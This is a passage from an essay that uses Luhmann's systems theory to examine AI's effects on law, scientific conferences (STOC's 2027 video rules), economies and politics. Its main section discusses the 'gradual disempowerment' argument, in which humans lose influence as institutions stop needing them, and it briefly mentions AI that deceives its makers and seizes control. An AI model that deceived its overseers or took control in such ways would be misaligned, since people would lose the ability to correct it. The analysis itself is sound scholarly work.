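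This is upstream selection almost exactly as Markou describes it, and the ruling brings scores of this kind under the regulation's safeguards, which can include a right to contest the result and have a person review it. The ruling did not settle which facts Schufa may count or how heavily. A lender can also argue that it gave the score little weight, and an applicant will struggle to prove otherwise. Still, Markou goes too far when he writes that law remains "structurally unable to challenge the conditions of decision". Legislators can give courts the means to do so, and in this case they had. He is more convincing on how few people have the time, money and information to use those means.

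### Software that writes reasons

Markou's examples mostly concern software that produces scores or classifications, and one of his remedies is to insist that officials give reasons. Language models complicate that remedy because they can write reasons. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Both later told Senator Chuck Grassley that staff had used AI in drafting. The lawyers caught the errors because they read the rulings closely and had a motive to find mistakes.

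A fluent and accurate letter of refusal would be harder to deal with. If one model scored a benefit claim and another wrote the letter, the claimant could dispute the reasons it gave, but those reasons might have had nothing to do with the refusal.

*When Programmes Disagree About Programmes* (Roth and Lien, 2026) treats this as part of a wider change in organisations. In Luhmann's account, organisations reproduce themselves through decisions. Decision programmes guide those decisions, either as if-then rules ("if income exceeds the limit, refuse") or as goals ("reduce overpayments"). Roth and Lien argue that computational programmes increasingly prepare, filter or produce an organisation's decisions. They propose treating language models as decision programmes too, because a model's output can become a premise for later decisions. Interactions between organisations would then increasingly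 take place between their programmes.

Their illustration is a poem written in C++. The code defines an empty class called "love", throws it as an error and never catches it, so the program crashes. ChatGPT and Gemini at first both interpreted the poem as being about emotion. After the researchers passed the models' replies back and forth, Gemini described the crash as a kind of sacrifice, while ChatGPT described the program as simply incapable of surviving. Roth and Lien suggest that programmes which respond to one another may settle into opposed positions instead of converging. They rightly do not present this as a test, because the researchers chose which replies to pass on and asked each model to react to the other.

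The proposal also blurs the legally important difference between a rule and something that applies rules. Robodebt's averaging rule was a programme in Luhmann's sense, and Carney could state it, compare it with the legislation and find that the two conflicted. Nobody can quote a language model's weights in an appeal as a rule to be compared in this way. A model that drafts refusals is more like a clerk who has read the rules than like the rules themselves, because it can misread them in one case and read them correctly in the next.

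### A conference that asks for videos

In science, AI can cause trouble even when its results are correct. The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and its programme committee of 99 researchers changed the rules for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee did so because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee feared receiving too many papers to discuss properly, many of them mediocre, and having speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own work.

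STOC's 2025 and 2026 editions each drew about 800 submissions. For 2027, the committee thought it would likely receive 1,200 to 1,600, and possibly many more without new rules. In early November 2026, the conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665. The number may have fallen since, because authors had until 16 November to upload a video, and the committee treats a paper without one as withdrawn.

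The STOC call for papers requires every author to be human, and under the new rules nobody may appear on more than five submissions. Papers are public and carry their authors' names. At least one author must explain the work in a 20- to 30-minute video. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Authors and reviewers may use language models, though the committee expects them to disclose how.

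Luhmann's theory is one way to understand these changes, although the committee does not mention him and this application of it does not come from his followers. The conference has kept science's code, since a proof is still correct or incorrect regardless of who or what found it. Reviewers may even use a language model to help check it. The new rules around that code affect which of the many correct proofs are considered.

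Luhmann thought that science handles this problem largely through reputation, which researchers use to decide whose work to read because they cannot read everything. An important theorem used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject. It is now weaker evidence, so the committee also asks for a talk.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* fit this reading less well, because they permit reviewers to reject a paper solely for a poor talk, without considering its technical merits. Such a rejection does not mean that the proof is untrue, and conferences have always turned down correct papers that seemed dull. But if many conferences and journals adopted the rule, a correct and important result could go unread because no human author was able to explain it.

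The committee has added friction of roughly the kind that Markou wants to preserve in law. Adding friction is easier for a conference, which can turn papers away, than for a welfare office, which has to decide every claim. The new requirement may be easy to evade, because nobody can interrupt a recording with a question and an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote. Live questioning would test understanding better, but interviews about 1,665 papers would use up the time the committee is trying to save.

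Esposito argues that communication does not require a machine to understand anything. This applies well to the papers, since other researchers can cite and extend a correct proof even if nobody understood it when it was submitted. It applies less well to the conference talks, where an author who cannot explain why the problem matters or what to try next gives the audience little to respond to, and the discussion soon stops. An AI that could explain these things might keep the discussion going, but STOC's rules do not allow it to give the talk.

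## Gradual disempowerment and systems beyond human influence

Courts and conferences still need people, at least to bring appeals and give talks. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens to a society whose institutions no longer need them. They argue that humanity could lose control without any sudden event, through many small decisions that each made sense to whoever took them. Most warnings about AI do describe a sudden event, such as a system that deceives its makers and seizes control.

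Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want. People secure this partly by explicit means, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But they also have influence without trying, because institutions run on human labour and thinking. A firm has to pay its workers, who then spend the money on things they like. A government that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a harmful ideology dies out if it destroys the communities that believe in it. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more than the explicit kind, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

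In the US statistics that Kulveit and colleagues retrieved in December 2024, consumer spending was around 70% of GDP, and labour's share had stayed near 60% for over a century. People in this economy mostly make things for other people. Consumer spending would be a poor warning sign that this was changing, though. If a government handed out the profits of AI firms, spending could stay at 70% of GDP while labour's share fell to zero. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital.

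Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate. AI may take over that part too, and a firm that insists on human oversight may then lose business to one that doesn't. People might grow richer while losing influence over decisions or, in a harsher outcome, struggle to afford necessities because AI firms outbid them for land and energy.

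Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of these changes to depend more on how people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. A hospital might own software that reads scans better than its radiologists and still need years to change its contracts, training and insurance. Such delays count heavily against forecasts of a sudden transformation, but less against an argument about slow change. Still, as long as human organisations are the bottleneck, AI has not replaced the people in them, and by the reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues those people keep some influence. But the bottleneck also costs money, so competitors have a reason to remove it.

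### The two theories compared

Kulveit and colleagues cite the British sociologist Anthony Giddens on societal systems but do not cite Luhmann, so the comparison with him is not theirs. Their three systems (the economy, culture and the state) only partly match his. Both include the economy, but Luhmann's political system is wider than the state, and he has no function system called culture, which in his scheme would be spread over art, religion, education and the mass media. Still, both theories describe systems that follow their own logic with no centre in charge, and both predict harm that nobody planned.

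Luhmann's theory and the gradual disempowerment argument differ on whether people ever steered social systems. In Luhmann's account, people are outside society, and their wishes reach the economy or politics only as disturbances. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) draws on him to make a similar point, that people mostly find themselves subject to social systems rather than choosing to join them. On this view, people have less influence to lose than the disempowerment argument assumes.

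But in Luhmann's theory, too, society depends on people, because communication cannot continue without minds to follow it. Spreen (2023), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, quotes Luhmann's remark that "sufficient consciousness must always be available". If computers ever took the place of minds, a possibility Luhmann left open, society in his theory would no longer need people. Spreen asks whether a future society could function without humans, but dismisses stories of an escaped superintelligence because they treat technology as evolving by itself. The scenario of Kulveit and colleagues does not rely on that assumption, since firms and ministries decide to adopt AI at each step.

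Luhmann's early work on automation shows what his approach can miss. According to Spreen, he argued in 1966 that automating an organisation needs no special ethics as long as the machine reaches the same decisions as the staff would. German soldiers may refuse an order that violates human dignity, and a government that knows this may never give one. Drones could pass Luhmann's test by carrying out every order the soldiers would have carried out, but the government would no longer have the risk of refusal as a reason to hold back.

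The theories also differ on whether power in one system converts into power in another. Kulveit and colleagues think it does, and list ways in which the economy, culture and states each influence the other two. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Luhmann's principle of closure limits this conversion, because a payment does not itself make law and politicians respond to it by political criteria. But closure concerns a system's own operations and still allows outside effects, so the theories disagree less than they seem to. A minister who fears losing a factory, for instance, may change a bill without being paid. Closure does help explain why money sometimes fails to bring political power. Tobacco firms still had a great deal of money but failed to stop many countries from banning smoking in restaurants.

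If AI wealth could reliably buy verdicts, research findings and elections, functional differentiation would end. Luhmann usually worried that function systems were too closed to respond to one another. Kulveit and colleagues add the opposite worry, that these systems may not be closed enough to stop money from deciding their outcomes.

Finally, Kulveit and colleagues judge the outcome by whether systems give people what they want. This standard is awkward because, as they admit, culture shapes what people want, and a culture made by AI might leave people content with very little. They would still count the loss of influence as a loss, so they are using two standards. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) helps to separate the two by arguing that deferring to someone else is not disempowering in itself, but that people shut out of central systems have fewer ways to express their values through them. Luhmann's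 theory supplies neither standard. It holds that society continues as long as communication does, and it gives no reason to object if nobody benefits.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI firms and sharing out the money to make up for lost wages could make things worse. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a country earns 100 a year, 60 of it in wages and 40 in profits. The government takes 40% of wages and 15% of profits, so workers supply 24 of its revenue of 30 and have 36 left to live on. Then AI doubles national income to 200, with 20 in wages and 180 in profits. The government still takes 40% of wages but now takes half of profits, and it pays citizens a dividend of 60. Citizens now have 72 to live on, twice what workers had before, but workers supply only 8 of the government's revenue of 98.

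People are twice as rich and much weaker. A general strike would once have cut off most of the government's revenue, but now it would threaten about 8%. The government could take away 60 of their 72 in income by stopping the dividend. Those payments restored people's income but also gave the state power over them, at a time when the state depends on them less.

The evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. They need their citizens' taxes less and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Norway is a weak counterexample. It remains a democracy despite large oil revenues, but it was one before it found the oil, and it still taxes its workers and needs their labour. Pensioners are a stronger counterexample, because they do little paid work, yet politicians court them for their votes.

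In Luhmann's terms, taxes would still couple politics to the economy, and politics would still sort communication by government and opposition, so an opposition party could, for example, promise a bigger dividend. All this assumes that the country keeps holding elections, and Luhmann's theory gives little indication of whether it would. Kulveit and colleagues at least point out that the government would lose less by abolishing them.

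Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would resist. He complains that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out conflict, collective action and anything else that might slow the process. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers, whose union demanded protection from AI in 2023. He expects a split between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced. In the invented country, that split could divide the dividend's recipients, some of whom would defend the firms that pay for it.

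This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes and revolts. They argue that both become less effective once employers have AI workers and governments have AI police. The writers could strike effectively because the studios still needed their scripts. So the timing of resistance matters more than whether it occurs. Jedlička answers this with what he calls a social singularity, a break in society that the expectation of advanced AI causes before the technology arrives. People who act on their fears early can still withhold their labour. He concedes that disempowerment could still proceed for a long time before any such break.

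Jedlička also faults the systems approach for neglecting agency and conflict, and this criticism applies to Luhmann too. Luhmann described conflict as communication in which one refusal is a response to another, but his account explains little about who starts a conflict or who wins.

### Whether politics can steer

Each of these remedies requires politics to change what other systems do. At a German political science congress in 1988, Luhmann debated the political scientist Fritz Scharpf on whether this is possible. Luhmann defined steering as reducing a difference, such as the gap between actual unemployment and a target. Politics can work on the differences it has defined for itself, but the economy responds to differences in prices and profits. Luhmann concluded that politics steers only itself, and that its laws become one more disturbance that firms have to factor into their calculations.

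Scharpf replied that Luhmann should have looked at organisations such as ministries, unions, firms and central banks, which can act, as function systems cannot. Their staff can also understand more than one system's logic, as when a manager reads both a statute and a balance sheet. Scharpf had compared how Austria, Britain, Sweden and West Germany handled the economic crisis of the 1970s, and found that their results on jobs and inflation depended partly on whether governments, unions and central banks could co-ordinate. Luhmann's general claim does little to explain these differences between countries.

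Scharpf is more convincing about the 1970s. But unions could bargain with governments because their members could stop work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that leverage. Scharpf's case for steering is therefore less reassuring about an automated economy than about the one he studied.

Willke (2016), in *Formas de autoorientación de la sociedad*, a translated chapter from a 1993 book, looks for a middle way. He agrees with Luhmann that no system can command the others from the top, and notes that co-ordination is difficult even where both sides want it. Part of his answer is "contextual intervention", in which politics influences the conditions under which a system regulates itself. For example, a government might tax AI revenue and use the money to make clerks cheaper to employ, leaving an insurer to decide how many to keep instead of ordering it to keep 500. Kulveit and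 colleagues propose a similar tax. They also expect firms to look for ways round such measures, and countries that adopt them to fall behind those that don't, so they regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps.

In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) proposes restoring top-down control, at least over AI agents. The proposal draws on Parsons, Luhmann's teacher at Harvard, who held that a society's values guide its norms, its norms guide its politics, and its politics guides its economy. Ruan compares this to a thermostat, which controls a furnace far more powerful than itself. Ruan derives sixteen institutions that a society of agents should have from Parsons' scheme, and checks for 64 component functions in OpenClaw, a network of agents that people run independently across the internet. At most 19% were present, or between 17% and 30% depending on how one scores the doubtful cases. The functions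 that should have linked one institution to another were all missing.

Ruan fairly states Luhmann's objection that values cannot direct an economy if each system processes only its own operations. Ruan replies that computer code can do so. On a blockchain, a shared ledger that runs programs automatically, code can reject any payment that the rules do not authorise, without any agent having to understand or accept the reason. Ruan concedes that the objection still applies wherever governance depends on persuasion, social sanctions or ordinary courts.

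Ruan sorts the sixteen institutions by how far code can enforce them. Code alone can enforce only six, and five others need human judgement as well. All four institutions that deal with values are in the group that depends on human agreement, so the top of the hierarchy is the part that code can enforce least. In January 2026 researchers found 1,184 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace. Code could have confiscated a deposit from whoever uploaded them, but somebody would first have had to decide what counted as malicious.

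### Losing the working role

Late in life Luhmann came to think that exclusion spreads from one function system to others more easily than inclusion does. A person without papers, for example, may have no job, no bank account and no way to go to court. Luhmann suggested that the distinction between included and excluded people might come to precede all the other codes, such as legal/illegal. A court can consider whether an act was legal only if it recognizes the people involved as having legal standing.

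Spreen asks whether automation removes people's working roles and leaves them included mainly through public ones. Luhmann's claim that exclusion from one function system can lead to exclusion from others suggests what could follow, though Spreen does not apply it this way. A translator who loses her work to AI can still vote, sue and shop, but without her wages she may soon be unable to pay for shopping or a lawyer. A dividend would stop the exclusion from spreading at this point, because it would give her an income without a job. Luhmann was also thinking of people whom the authorities barely registered, whereas the translator still has a passport and an address.

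A dividend would not replace the influence that people have through working roles. Most people have never had a working role in law or science, and this has not excluded them from either, but there have always been people who interpret the statutes and choose the experiments. If AI took over those roles too, everyone would be only a member of the public in every function system. They could still complain, but no person would have to deal with the complaint.

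Luhmann distinguishes risk, which comes from one's own decision, from danger, which comes from outside. AI is a risk for the publisher that chooses to replace the translator with it, but a danger for the translator. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* concludes that it makes no sense to ask people in her position to trust AI, since they never decided to use it. They can instead criticise the institutions that did.

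### Rights against systems

Gunther Teubner, a German legal scholar who builds on Luhmann, argues in *The Anonymous Matrix* (2006) that fundamental rights should protect people from other autonomous systems as well as from the state. Constitutions first directed rights against governments because political power was the obvious threat. But markets and scientific research can also damage bodies and minds, often without any individual intending it. The "matrix" of his title is the chain of communications that causes this damage.

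One of Teubner's cases concerns HIV drugs in South Africa. In 2002 Hazel Tau and others, including patients and campaigners, complained to the country's Competition Commission that two drug companies were charging excessive prices. The companies were doing what patents and markets reward, and replacing their managers would not have changed that. But a court needs a defendant, so in practice the law has to hold a company responsible for harm that comes from a whole system. Teubner accepts that this translation into legal terms is imperfect.

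Teubner's broader remedy is societal constitutionalism, which Markou relies on in his defence of law. Under it, other systems would develop limits on themselves, as politics did with constitutions. Because they rarely do so voluntarily, courts, protesters and the public have to press them. In finance, for example, Teubner favours ending commercial banks' power to create money through lending. A comparable rule might prevent AI systems from owning assets, which Kulveit and colleagues list as a possible measure.

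Teubner's remedy provides a standard that Luhmann's theory lacks, because it treats harm to bodies and minds as a violation regardless of the system's own code. But it depends on outside pressure, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken as people lose their economic usefulness. The South African case suggests that economic usefulness is not the only source of pressure. Many of the patients were too poor to matter much as customers, yet in 2003 the Commission found against the companies, which then agreed to let other manufacturers make cheaper versions. However, human campaigners and lawyers helped the patients, and human officials heard their complaint.
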